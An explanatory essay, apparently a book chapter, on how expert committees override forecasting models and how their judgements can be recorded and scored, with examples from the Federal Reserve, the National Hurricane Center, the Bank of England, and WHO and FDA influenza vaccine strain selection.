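Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, looked at what policymakers said as well as the numbers they submitted. They used software to measure how much FOMC transcripts and staff documents from nearly 40 years discussed economic conditions and risks, and how positive or negative the language was. They then tested whether the committee's words helped to predict outcomes after accounting for the staff's words. They found that the committee's discussion of risks improved estimates of how likely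 unusually bad or good results were, especially for GDP growth.

A discussion can therefore be informative even when the committee's central forecast is not. For inflation, the study found value in both the numbers and the discussion, but only after a broader set of measures was extracted from the text. Because text can be measured in so many ways, the finding should be tested on later transcripts, using measures fixed in advance.

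### Forecasts as worst cases

Ellison and Sargent defend the FOMC by arguing that its published forecasts describe the bad scenarios policymakers are guarding against, so nobody should score them as best guesses. In their view, policymakers distrust the staff's model and want an interest rate that will work tolerably well even if the model is wrong.

The theory has a precise form. Policymakers take the staff's probability for each outcome and give more weight to outcomes that would do more damage:

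new weight = staff probability × exp(loss/*θ*)

They then rescale the weights to add up to 1. A small *θ* means that they have little trust in the model.

Suppose the staff see an 80% chance of 2% inflation and a 20% chance of 5%. Their average forecast is 2.6%. If the target is 2% and the loss is the squared distance from it, the two losses are 0 and 9. With *θ* at 9, the weight on high inflation becomes 0.2 × 2.72, or 0.54, while the weight on low inflation stays at 0.8. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives high inflation a probability of 40%, and the committee's figure is 3.2%. With *θ* at 18, the committee's figure is 2.9%. If the staff's probabilities are right, the committee's figure will predict inflation less well, as the Romers found, even though the committee understands the economy just as well as the staff.

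The FOMC's inflation forecasts were higher than the staff's on average, which fits the worst-case theory, but its unemployment forecasts were lower, which is harder for the theory to explain. Ellison and Sargent reply that low unemployment with high inflation can signal worse inflation later. In their model, this combination is the worst case for a plausible range of assumptions, if policymakers worry more about misjudging the economy's present state than about misjudging how it will develop.

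This shows that the theory can fit the Romers' results, but not that policymakers actually produced their forecasts this way. The theory is also hard to refute, because under it even low unemployment can be a bad sign. The Romers' third finding doesn't help to decide whether the forecasts were worst cases or mistakes, because a committee would act on either.

Policymakers do sometimes guard against unlikely disasters. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, said that in 2003 the FOMC cut its interest rate to an unusually low level and kept it there partly because it feared deflation, a fall in prices that can leave the economy weak with rates stuck at zero. But this is evidence about how the committee set interest rates, and it could have guarded against deflation that way while still publishing its best guess as its forecast.

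If policymakers publish worst cases, their inflation forecasts in 2003 should have been lower than the staff's, the reverse of the usual pattern. Asking each member for two numbers, the most likely outcome and the one they most want to guard against, would be a more direct test. Evaluators could score the first for accuracy and check whether outcomes like the second happened about as often as members had implied.

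### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even honest best guesses would be hard to score, because policymakers act on them. Suppose the staff forecast 2.5% inflation and the committee forecasts 3.0%, and the committee is right about what would happen if interest rates stayed the same. It raises rates, which holds inflation to 2.5%. An evaluator would conclude that the staff were exactly right and the committee added nothing.

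This feedback could produce the Romers' result even if policymakers forecast well, and the Romers' finding that differences between the forecasts affected interest rates makes that more plausible. But the effect takes time. Ciccarelli's slides include a euro-area estimate that a change in interest rates has its largest effect on unemployment after 12 months and on inflation after 25. If only a fifth of the half-point effect had appeared by the date of the forecast, inflation would be 2.9%, still much closer to the committee's 3.0% than to the staff's 2.5%. Feedback can therefore explain a good deal at a lead time of two years, but much less at lead times under a year.

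Nowcasts give the clearest evidence about judgement because a vote this month has little time to change this quarter's GDP. Policy therefore has little effect on the outcomes in the ECB's comparison of staff with models or in the GDPNow record. The forecasts that matter most for interest rates cover later periods, when policy has a larger effect.

An evaluator can try to remove that effect:

corrected error = outcome − forecast − effect of the policy change

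Suppose a committee forecasts 3.5% inflation if interest rates stay the same, then raises them, and inflation comes in at 2.4%. The raw error is −1.1 points. If the increase lowered inflation by 1.0 point, the corrected error is −0.1 and the forecast was accurate. If it lowered inflation by only 0.4, the corrected error is −0.7. The size of the effect has to be estimated with a model, possibly the one being tested, and it varies with conditions. Ciccarelli reports that interest rates have weaker effects when uncertainty is high.

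ECB staff have made a similar correction for energy and food prices. They reran their December 2021 inflation forecast through one of the bank's main models, using the paths that energy prices, food prices and other assumptions later took. On a slide, Ciccarelli asks whether the bank could have done better with one of its core models and answers "YES". The rerun helps to separate wrong assumptions from faults in the model, but nobody knew those prices in December 2021, so it is not evidence that staff should have adjusted the model less.

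Central banks can also publish several forecasts, each for a different set of conditions. Ciccarelli argues that a single most likely path is no longer enough after large shocks, and that staff should work out the right policy response for each scenario. Evaluators could then score the scenario whose energy prices and interest rates came closest to what happened. They would have fewer forecasts to score, since most scenarios never come true, but they would be less likely to penalise a committee for preventing the inflation it had predicted.

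## Does recording disagreement make decisions better?

The Romers could compare the forecasts of the Fed's policymakers with those of its staff only because the Fed had kept both sets and later released them. Most bodies keep less, and their records usually cover either disagreement among committee members or disagreement between the committee and its model, but not both.

Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.4%. Three members who expect 2.2%, 2.4% and 2.6% disagree with each other, but their average matches the model. Three others who expect 2.8%, 2.9% and 3.0% nearly agree, and together they overrule the model by half a point. The members' average squared distance from the model splits into the two kinds of disagreement, just as squared error splits into bias and noise:

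average squared distance = (members' average − model's forecast)² + variance of the members' forecasts

For the members who accept the model, the total is 0.027, all of it variance. For those who overrule it, the total is 0.257, of which 0.25 comes from the gap between the group and the model and only 0.007 is variance. Minutes that described only the differences between members would therefore make the committee that accepted the model look more divided than the one that overruled it.

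### What each body records

The National Hurricane Center records disagreement with models. One forecaster signs each discussion, names the aids that shaped the forecast and gives reasons, as Papin did for Isaias. But the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) gives positions and wind speeds only for the official forecast, so readers have to find GDMI's positions elsewhere to see how far Papin departed from it. And because only one forecaster signs, nobody outside the office learns whether a colleague would have drawn the track farther east.

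The Bank of England publishes each Monetary Policy Committee member's vote by name, and since November 2025 the minutes have included a statement from each member. These statements explain why members disagree about interest rates, but they don't compare each member's inflation forecast with an unadjusted forecast from COMPASS, the Bank's economic model.

The US Federal Reserve names the members who dissent and says what they would have preferred. In 2012 it also began publishing policymakers' interest-rate projections as anonymous dots on a chart. The dots show how widely the projections differ, but readers can't match a dot to a vote or find out whose projections tend to be wrong.

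At the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, a member who dissents enters a "reservation". The bank publishes a forecast of its own interest rate, so members can object to the planned path as well as to the current rate. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor until 2013, repeatedly argued for a lower path, which he expected to bring inflation closer to the target and reduce unemployment. A reservation like this is more useful to an evaluator than a bare "no" because it includes predictions. But the bank can follow only one path, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other.

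In early February 2015, the ECB published nothing directly about its internal debates and planned to release minutes only after 30 years, according to Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015). Later that month it began publishing accounts of its meetings, which now appear about four weeks after each meeting. The accounts attribute arguments to "some" or "a few" members, and the ECB still doesn't publish votes.

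WHO announces one agreed list of vaccine viruses. CIDRAP's *WHO advisers swap out H3N2 strains for next Northern Hemisphere flu vaccines* covers the February 2025 list and mentions no votes or dissents, although Ian Barr of WHO's Melbourne centre said that choosing the H3N2 virus is always difficult. The FDA's vaccine committee, which considers the same list for the United States, publishes its members' votes and a verbatim transcript.

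| Body | Disagreement among members | Disagreement with a model |
|---|---|---|
| National Hurricane Center | Not recorded; one forecaster signs | Aids named and reasons given, mostly without the aids' figures |
| Bank of England | Named votes and individual statements | Not part of the voting record |
| US Federal Reserve | Named dissents, anonymous rate projections | Not part of the voting record; staff forecasts released years later |
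| Riksbank | Named reservations, some with another rate path | Not part of the reservations |
| ECB | Arguments without names; no votes | Not part of the accounts' record of who disagreed |
| WHO vaccine meeting | One agreed list | Not published |
| FDA vaccine committee | Named votes and a full transcript | Recorded only if someone brings it up |

### What members asked at the FDA

The FDA's public record was interrupted in 2025, when the US health department cancelled the committee's March meeting on influenza strains. The department gave no explanation, according to BioSpace's *FDA Makes Flu Vaccine Recommendations Without Convening Advisors*. The FDA instead chose the strains after a closed meeting with other government agencies, held on the day the committee had been due to meet. Mezher (2025) reports in *FDA makes flu vaccine recommendations after canceled VRBPAC, closed-door meeting*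 that the agency had not announced the closed meeting in advance.

The committee has since resumed its work on influenza strains. It voted on the southern hemisphere vaccine in October 2025 and the northern one in March 2026. In June, it endorsed an mRNA influenza vaccine by nine votes to none, according to Drug Topics' *FDA Committee Votes Unanimously to Recommend mRNA Flu Vaccine* (2026).

At the March meeting, Stanley Perlman, a coronavirus specialist, asked Rebecca Kondor whether the CDC was using or considering AI to predict changes in the virus (FDA, *191st Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee*, 2026, transcript). Kondor said that collaborators at Previr and Nextstrain had for several years been predicting which viruses would probably dominate in the next three to six months. They also predicted which of the available vaccine candidates would work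 best. Perlman asked whether the predictions had been right. Kondor replied that they sometimes had, but that at other times the virus "outmaneuvers us all".

Nobody asked for a score or asked which viruses the models had favoured that year, and the chair called on the next member. Someone should also have asked about the time horizon, because a six-month forecast made in late February stops at the end of August, before the northern influenza season begins.

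Sarah Meyer of the CDC had noticed that the influenza B subclade C.3.1 was mostly confined to North America, and she asked whether anyone had predicted that it would keep expanding. Kondor replied that WHO's experts had discussed the choice. She explained that C.3.1 and its close relatives were causing the current influenza B epidemics and that vaccinated people of all ages had weak antibodies to them. Those are good reasons to choose a C.3.1 virus, but an evaluator can't tell from them what share of next winter's viruses the experts or the models expected C.3.1 to make up.

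All seven voting members present endorsed both the egg-based and the cell-based strains. FDA's *Summary Minutes 191st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) reports the votes and "general agreement" but leaves out the exchange about models. However, the minutes name the correct H3N2 virus for the cell-based vaccines, whereas the chair, Arnold Monto, read out the egg-grown one when he put that question to the committee.

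The October vote of nine to none also did not reflect one member's doubt. According to the FDA's *190th Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2025), Hana El Sahly, then the chair, asked why WHO had not chosen an influenza B virus closer to C.3.1. Kondor answered that laboratories had found few such viruses outside the Northern Hemisphere. El Sahly voted for the old strain but said she was "a bit anxious" about it.

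Five months later, after WHO had switched to C.3.1 for the northern vaccine, the FDA's David Kaslow praised the committee's advice to watch the old strain. The October choice was for the southern hemisphere, so the switch doesn't show that it was wrong. El Sahly had also given no probability that C.3.1 would spread there, so nobody can score her warning.

In answer to the March questions, Kondor also gave a reason for the September choice of H3N2 strain that she had not given in October. She said that the CDC had first detected the viruses later called subclade K in early August 2025 and was working at full speed on vaccine candidates by the end of the month. None was ready for WHO's September meeting, which was part of the reason for choosing J.2.4. An evaluator with only the October transcript might have concluded from the choice of J.2.4 that the experts underestimated K.

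A written objection may achieve little if nobody has to answer it. In October several members asked whether a vaccine could include two H3N2 viruses, because the existing branches differed so much. The FDA's Jerry Weir said manufacturers would first have to show that the two viruses didn't interfere with each other and that laboratories could measure the dose of each. In March members raised the idea again, and Monto complained that they had seen very little data. Beverly Taylor of the manufacturer CSL Seqirus replied that trials were expensive and companies would want to see more support first. Both transcripts record the problem clearly, but neither names anyone responsible for solving it.

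Unanimous votes are also weak evidence that each member reached the same conclusion independently. Members vote simultaneously and can't change their votes, so they can't copy each other at the last moment. But they have all just heard the same presentation, and they vote on a list that WHO has already agreed on. Meyer cited alignment with WHO as one of her reasons for voting yes in October. In March, Monto didn't ask members to explain their votes because, he said, they generally agreed.

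### When the Fed's members learned of the transcripts

The best evidence on how a public record affects a committee comes from the US Federal Reserve. For years, staff recorded the Fed's interest-rate meetings to help them write minutes, and most members thought the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that typed transcripts survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew outsiders would eventually read the transcripts.

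Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for two effects of transparency. Members might prepare more carefully (discipline), or they might avoid saying anything that could make them look foolish (conformity). The researchers used software that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together and treats each statement as a mixture of those topics. They could then measure how many topics a member covered and how closely the member's choice of topics followed the chair's.

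A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would be misleading, because the economy changed too. The researchers therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more reason to care about how they look, since outsiders know less about their ability, so publication should affect them more. The calculation is

effect = (newer members after − newer members before) − (experienced members after − experienced members before)

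Suppose newer members cited 10 statistics per meeting before the change and 14 after it, while experienced members went from 12 to 13. The estimated effect is the newer members' increase of 4 minus the experienced members' increase of 1, or 3 statistics per meeting. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession that gave everyone more to discuss, cancels out.

The study found both discipline and conformity. Newer members brought more data to the discussion of the economy, which suggests better preparation. In the interest rate debate that followed, they participated less and kept closer to the chair's topics. The researchers measured a member's influence by whether colleagues later took up the topics that member had raised. By that measure newer members became more influential, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline probably outweighed conformity.

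That is encouraging for supporters of a public record, but influential members can still be wrong, and the study did not test whether the Fed set better interest rates or made better forecasts after 1993. Its comparison of newer and experienced members would also miss any increase in conformity that was equal in both groups.

The results also suggest a risk in recording disagreement with a model. Forecasters who have to sign a reason for every override may look harder for a sound one, which would be useful. But they may also decide that it is safer to copy the model, because nobody gets into trouble for an error the model also made. They would then be conforming to the model rather than to the chair.

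### Committees in the laboratory

Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, and John Morgan tested whether groups set interest rates better than individuals. For *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), they had Princeton students run a simulated economy, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five. At some point, demand in the economy rose or fell without warning. The players had to notice this through random fluctuations in the data and change the interest rate. They aimed for 5% unemployment and 2% inflation, and their score each quarter was

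score = 100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|

Players lost another 10 points for changing the interest rate, to discourage them from reacting to every fluctuation. For example, with unemployment at 5.5% and inflation at 3%, a player scored 100 − 5 − 10 = 85, or 75 if they had changed the rate that quarter.

The groups scored better on average than the individuals, and they didn't wait for significantly more data before acting. Groups that decided by majority and groups that had to be unanimous did not differ significantly in speed. A second experiment, in which players had to detect a change in the mix of coloured balls in an urn, gave similar results.

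All the players saw the same data, so the groups had no private information to pool. Discussion, or the cancelling out of individual mistakes, must have helped them do better. This supports having several people make the decision, but provides little evidence about whether they should publish their disagreements, because the students all wanted the same score and had no reputation to protect. A central banker who prefers lower unemployment, or who hopes for reappointment, may behave differently when a vote is public or when the committee insists on unanimity.

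### Private discussion and public reasons

Policymakers who favour private meetings generally accept that the public is entitled to some information, but they worry that too much openness makes the meetings less useful. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) mention this concern in a summary of an earlier version of their study. Members may read out prepared statements instead of listening, or refuse to change their minds because they have already committed themselves in public. The heads of national central banks at the ECB are supposed to vote for the good of the whole euro area, and published votes could expose them to pressure from their own governments. WHO also relies on researchers who share early results in confidence and might stop if the discussion were public.

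The case for a public record is that closed meetings are hard to learn from. In March 2026 Kondor recalled that WHO's experts had faced "quite a conundrum" over H3N2 in February 2025. Antibodies to the J.2 viruses did not recognise two emerging subclades, J.2.3 and J.2.4, very well. J.2.4 was the ancestor of subclade K, but it was not the obvious choice at the time because J.2.3 was spreading too. J.2.3 later became common in Central and South America. Americans learned about this debate from a public meeting 13 months later. The health department had cancelled the meeting at which committee members could have asked about it before the season.

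An open meeting in March 2025 would probably not have changed the vaccine. The committee accepted WHO's list unchanged at both of its next strain meetings, and manufacturers were already short of time. But at an open meeting the experts could have explained, before anyone knew the result, how close the choice was and what they expected from each subclade.

Delaying publication is a partial compromise. The Fed releases its transcripts after about five years and the Bank of England after eight, which protects discussions that could move financial markets. But the members Hansen and colleagues studied became more cautious even though they knew the transcripts would stay unpublished for five years, so delay alone doesn't remove the pressure to conform.

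Keeping the discussion private and publishing the forecasts may work better. Members would write down their own forecasts before they met, so that nobody could adjust them to match the chair's, and an evaluator outside the committee would record who made each one. The public would see the forecasts without names, as it does with the Fed's dots, but the evaluator could still tell each member how accurate they had been. Members could think aloud in the meeting without worrying about a transcript. Votes would still be public, because people who set interest rates should have to defend their decisions.

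### The minimum record of an override

An override can be scored later if the committee records only four things: the model's forecast, the experts' own forecast, the reason for the difference, and how much the experts expect to reduce the error. The table gives invented examples for the three kinds of committee.

| Entry | Hurricane wind, 24 hours ahead | Inflation, one year ahead | Influenza, next winter |
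|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 90 knots | 2.4% | Clade A causes 60% of cases |
| Experts' forecast | 100 knots | 2.8% | Clade A causes 40% of cases |
| Reason | An aircraft found a complete eyewall after the model run began | The government announced a sales tax rise that the model leaves out | New blood tests show that many people are already immune to clade A |
| Expected reduction in error | 4 knots | 0.2 points | 10 points |

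The last entry records how confident the experts are. An override cannot reduce the error by more than the difference between the two forecasts, so a forecaster who changes the predicted wind speed by 10 knots and expects to reduce the error by 15 has made a mistake, which software could detect immediately.

If the outcome doesn't fall between the two forecasts, the override either gains the full distance, *D*, or loses it. With a probability *p* of having moved in the right direction, the expected reduction in error is

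*pD* − (1 − *p*)*D* = *D*(2*p* − 1)

The hurricane forecaster who moves the forecast by 10 knots and expects to gain 4 is therefore about 70% sure of the direction, since 10 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 4. The economists who move their forecast by 0.4 points and expect to gain 0.2 are about 75% sure. Experts who expect a gain close to zero think they are about as likely to be wrong as right, so they might as well keep the model's forecast.

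The reason has to be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "an aircraft found a complete eyewall at 05:40" rather than "upside risks". Constraints and aims belong in a separate explanation of the decision, not in the forecast. In September 2025, for example, WHO could have published its forecast for the viruses that became subclade K and stated separately that no K candidate was ready. Instead, Kondor had to supply that reason six months later.

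Experts should record both their own forecast and the model's, even when they accept the model's. If only overrides required an entry, experts could most easily avoid the extra work and any later criticism by not overriding. Evaluators also need the accepted forecasts to see whether experts can tell when the model needs correcting. This would add little work at the Hurricane Center, where computers already hold both forecasts. The forecaster would only add a sentence and a number when the two differed.

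Each committee member would need to fill in a form before the discussion, and the committee would need to fill in another for the forecast it finally agreed on. The individual forms would show how much members disagreed with each other, and the final form would show how far the committee departed from its model.

A weather office could run an experiment to test whether filling in the form improves its forecasts. It could require the form on a randomly chosen half of its shifts and compare how much the official forecasts improved on the guidance with and without it. Forecasters might make fewer overrides on the shifts with the form. If the remaining overrides helped more, the form would have encouraged discipline, but if forecasters simply copied the model more often and lost some of their good corrections along with the bad ones, it would have encouraged conformity.

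## Can a committee learn from its misses?

A committee can learn from a written forecast only after someone compares it with what happened. The National Hurricane Center makes that comparison every year. The Bank of England now publishes one in a dedicated report, after badly underestimating the inflation of 2021–22. WHO's vaccine advisers review the circulating viruses twice a year but don't appear to publish regular evaluations of their own choices.

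### The Hurricane Center's annual score

After each hurricane season, the Center's specialists write a report on every storm and determine its best track. They then score the official forecasts and the main models against those tracks and publish the results in the spring. Philippe Papin, who forecast Isaias, co-wrote the report on the 2025 forecasts with three others, so the forecasters are partly marking their own work. But they use the same simple measures every year, which leaves them little room to be lenient.

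Two of the scores are also official performance measures under a 1993 US law, the Government Performance and Results Act. The 2025 goals for 48-hour Atlantic forecasts were average errors of 52 nautical miles for track and 10 knots for wind speed. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center missed both, with errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots.

The track miss is too small to mean much. The wind miss is large, but mostly because so many storms strengthened abruptly. With that year's baseline error of 23.1 knots, meeting the target would have required a skill of 57%, far above the 41% that forecasters achieved. In an easy year, mediocre forecasts could meet the same target. Setting the target for skill rather than error would avoid both problems.

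The tables of bias are more useful to a forecaster. In the Atlantic in 2025, wind forecasts made five days ahead were 8.8 knots too low on average, compared with 1.6 knots over the previous five years. That season's unusual storms may have been the cause. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasts were 5.7 knots too low, almost the same as the 5.6 knots of the previous five years. Forecasters have evidently known about that bias for some time but have not removed it.

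The Center's forecasters may have a reason for not correcting the bias, which comes largely from a minority of storms that ended up much stronger than forecast. Adding 5 or 6 knots to every forecast would remove the bias, but it would make many ordinary forecasts worse, and the Center judges itself on the average size of its errors. The remedy is to recognise the storms that will strengthen, which is much harder than adding a constant.

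Each year the Center recalculates its forecast cone from the official errors of the latest five seasons, so its misses change the cone without any forecaster having to admit a fault or defend a habit. For 2026 the Atlantic circle for 48 hours ahead shrank from 67 nautical miles to 62, and the one for 120 hours from 213 to 200. However, a sudden change in accuracy takes five years to affect the cone fully, and the cone is as wide for a storm that is easy to forecast as for one that is hard.

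Forecasts of the most violent storms have improved too. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, compare Hurricane Melissa with the three previous hurricanes to come ashore in the Center's area at Category 5, the top of the scale: Michael in 2018, Dorian in 2019 and Otis in 2023. The forecasts of landfall strength were most accurate for Melissa. Forecasters gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a Category 5 strike, and the Center had never before predicted Category 5 for a storm that was still Category 1. According to the preview, better regional models and AI ensembles gave forecasters the confidence to be bolder, so a good part of the improvement came from their tools.

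The preview also highlights a track forecast, made four days before landfall, that missed by only about 11 nautical miles. The average error of Melissa's five-day forecasts was about 100 miles, so a forecast that close was partly luck. Reviewers who celebrate the best single forecast make the same mistake as those who punish the worst, because they judge skill by a result that partly depends on luck.

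### The Bank of England after the inflation surge

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and fall back towards its 2% target by the end of 2023. In the last quarter of 2022 inflation was 10.8%, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, who reported in April 2024. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but by about as much as those of other UK forecasters and major central banks. He recommended that staff identify and explain significant errors, particularly those not caused by wrong assumptions about variables such as energy prices. He also recommended that staff meet the Monetary Policy Committee regularly to discuss whether the errors called for a change of model or judgement.

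The Bank had published short yearly reviews of its forecast errors for more than a decade, and its Independent Evaluation Office produced a longer study in 2015. The *Forecast Evaluation Report* of January 2026 combines the two approaches. In the accompanying technical paper, Abiry and colleagues explain its methods, which test forecasts for accuracy, unbiasedness and efficiency.

**Accuracy** is the size of a typical error, which the Bank measures as the square root of the mean squared error. For inflation forecasts one year ahead, this error rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. Because some periods are harder to forecast than others, evaluators divide a rival's error by the Bank's, so a ratio above 1 favours the Bank. They then use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the average gap in squared errors is larger than chance would produce.

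No rival was consistently more accurate than the Bank of England, but some were better at particular forecasts. The unadjusted COMPASS model, given the Bank's own assumptions, had inflation errors 8% or 9% smaller than the Bank's at two and three years ahead. For unemployment one year ahead, a simple model that used only past unemployment had an error about a fifth smaller. The Bank attributes part of that gap to repeated changes in the end date of the government's pandemic job support scheme, but notes that its errors were also relatively large at other times.

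**Unbiasedness** means the errors average about zero. The table gives the average of outcome minus forecast, in percentage points, so a positive number means the forecasts were too low on average.

| Forecast | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Wage growth, one year ahead | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Wage growth, two years ahead | −0.8 | 3.1 |
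| Unemployment, one year ahead | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Unemployment, two years ahead | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The wage figures show that correcting for a past bias can make forecasts worse. If a committee had noticed in 2019 that its wage forecasts were too high and had lowered them, its later errors would have been larger. The Bank's unemployment forecasts, by contrast, were too high in both periods, even though the 2015 study had already found unemployment forecasts to be biased. Publishing evidence of a bias evidently does not remove it, even when the bias lasts long enough to correct.

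**Efficiency** means that nobody could have improved the forecast with information available at the time. One test fits the equation

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast

If the forecasts are efficient, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* were 0.5 for growth, the Bank would have been predicting swings twice as large as those that followed, and should have predicted smaller ones. Another test is whether past revisions predict the next one. If staff who have lowered their unemployment forecast for a quarter several times usually lower it again, they are responding to news too slowly. The Hurricane Center seems to have done this when it moved Isaias's track east in steps. A third test compares revisions with the errors that remain. If staff raise their forecasts and outcomes still tend to be higher, the staff have underreacted.

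The inflation forecasts passed nearly all of these tests, while those for growth, wages and unemployment each failed some. Revisions to the growth and unemployment forecasts were predictable. In a further test across variables, inflation two or three years ahead tended to exceed the Bank's forecast when the Bank had forecast strong wage growth. The Bank may therefore have underestimated how much wages affect prices, and may also have underestimated how quickly and strongly higher interest rates reduce inflation. These results change with the period chosen, so the Bank treats them as reasons to investigate further.

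### Noticing a fault in time

All these tests work best on a long record, but a committee would like results sooner. For forecasts made since August 2021, the Bank has only 13 one-year-ahead errors and five three-year-ahead errors. Abiry and colleagues therefore add some quicker checks.

The simplest check is to compare a new error with past ones. The one-year-ahead inflation errors of 2022 were extreme compared with others since 2006, but by 2024 errors were back in the normal range. Staff can also recalculate the bias over a moving window of 16 quarters to see whether it has changed. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, since 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The fluctuation test allows for this by requiring stronger evidence in each window. It confirmed that the Bank's wage forecasts had switched from too high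 to too low.

Even this check is slow, because a two-year-ahead forecast can't be scored until two years have passed, and for the first two years after a change, most of the errors in a 16-quarter window predate it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), whose work Abiry and colleagues discuss, used each new error to look for a break in the trend and adjust the next forecast. They found that this could have beaten the Bank's inflation forecasts after the pandemic. But they already knew about the surge, so running the method on the next few years of forecasts would be a fairer test. The Bank may add the method to its tools.

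Revisions to the data add another delay, because a committee that reacts quickly may be learning from a figure that statisticians will change. The Bank's estimates of current growth since August 2021 had a typical error of 0.5 points when measured against the first official figures, and 1.4 points when measured against the most mature figures available.

To find out why a forecast missed, Bank of England staff rerun it, replacing its assumptions with what actually happened. The August 2021 inflation forecast missed by 8.2 percentage points. When staff gave their model, COMPASS, the actual paths of energy prices, world prices, interest rates and other assumptions, it accounted for 5.7 of those points. The other 2.5 could come from faults in the model or from shocks it does not include. This split is only reliable if COMPASS is right about how energy prices affect inflation, and staff had since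 rebuilt that part of the model. With a different model, the assumptions might explain less of the miss and the forecasters' own errors more.

### What the Bank changed

Besides improving how COMPASS handles energy, staff built a new model of global export prices, changed their policy tools to assume that interest rates take effect faster, and began checking the economy's capacity more than once a year. They have published their evaluation code and data so outsiders can repeat the tests. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) includes a box on the evaluation's findings alongside the next forecast.

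The change to the gas price assumption is the most instructive, because the Bank made it in the middle of the crisis. In August 2022 the Bank assumed in its central forecast that gas would stay at its record price, and predicted inflation of 13.1% at the end of the year. Inflation was 10.8%, partly because the government capped household energy prices. The committee had also considered a scenario in which gas followed the lower prices in futures markets, and in November it made that its main assumption. Gas prices then fell even faster. The August forecast for inflation in the third quarter of 2023 was 2.8 points too high and the November forecast was 1.2 points too high, though by November the Bank also had three more months of data.

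Judgement also helped. In 2023 and 2024 the committee raised its forecasts because it expected inflation and wage growth to fall slowly, and the Bank reports that this reduced the errors on average. Staff now intend to record such judgements more systematically and score them. Until they do, the Bank can't show how often these adjustments improve its forecasts.

### The influenza mismatch of 2014–15

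WHO's experts chose an H3N2 virus called A/Texas/50/2012 for the 2014–15 northern winter vaccine. On 25 September 2014, before that winter began, WHO replaced it with A/Switzerland/9715293/2013 for the 2015 southern hemisphere vaccine. Many of the H3N2 viruses that circulated between February and September differed from the Texas strain, according to *WHO recommendations for influenza virus vaccine composition for the 2015 southern hemisphere*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

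The Swiss virus was collected in 2013, as its name shows, so a virus of this kind existed before the experts met in February 2014. But one sample is weak evidence that a group of viruses will take over, and the September decision was based on viruses that had circulated from February onwards. The experts probably had little sign of the change when they chose.

Manufacturers could not switch strains in September, three months before US influenza activity peaked in late December. CDC (2015) reported that most of the season's H3N2 viruses differed from the vaccine strain, which made the vaccine less effective. According to an early US estimate, vaccination reduced the chance of needing medical care for H3N2 influenza by 22%, with a plausible range of 5% to 35%.

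A low figure like this reflects more than the experts' choice. In Canada, the estimated effectiveness against H3N2 was 53% among people vaccinated only for that season, −32% among those also vaccinated the year before, and −54% among those vaccinated three years running. A negative figure means that the group caught H3N2 more often than unvaccinated people. The ranges around these estimates are very wide, but people who received the same strain in the same winter seem to have fared differently depending on their earlier vaccinations.

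The laboratory evidence had also become harder to interpret. Katz (2015) explains in a set of CDC slides, *Vaccine Virus Selection update*, that many viruses in one of the new H3N2 groups barely clumped red blood cells, so the standard antibody test worked badly on them. Antibodies to the Swiss virus recognised most recent viruses well, as long as laboratories had grown the Swiss virus in cells. WHO chose that strain for the next northern winter too.

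WHO was trying to improve its methods before the mismatch. *Strengthening the influenza vaccine virus selection and development process* records the third in a series of expert consultations on the subject, held in Geneva on 1–3 April 2014, weeks after the choice and long before its outcome was known. In early 2015, ECDC's *WHO issues recommendation on the composition of influenza virus vaccines* described continuing work to obtain viruses sooner and use new technologies.

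The next consultation, in Hong Kong in November 2015, could take the 2014–15 mismatch into account. Its report, *Improving the selection and development of influenza vaccine viruses* (2017), accepts that with existing production schedules it would "remain impossible" to include a variant that emerged long after the strain-selection meeting. Experts now have tests that work on viruses that barely clump blood cells, serum from more groups of vaccinated people, and forecasts of which viruses will spread. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the mismatch. The February deadline remains, and eleven years after that mismatch, subclade K also emerged too late to be included in the vaccine.

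WHO publishes detailed results on how well antibodies to the current vaccine recognise recent viruses. These results could be used to score its choices, but readers have to combine them across seasons themselves, and the best-known tally of its H3N2 choices comes from the developers of a rival method, PREDAC. WHO could publish a running table with one row for each choice. Each row would give the share of the season's viruses that antibodies to the chosen strain recognised well, and the same figure for the previous strain and for the best candidate that the experts rejected. Laboratories would need to keep testing the rejected candidate for another year, which would take little extra work.

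### Why two decisions a year are too few

Even a perfect table would fill up slowly. Suppose that experts choose a well-matched strain 65% of the time and a model does so 55% of the time. That would be an important difference, since the experts would get one more season right in every ten. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and no more than a 5% chance of declaring one that does not exist. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent decisions needed on each side is

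*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2475)/0.01, or about 370, where 7.85 comes from the required power and false alarm rate. A committee that makes two decisions a year would take about 185 years to make that many.

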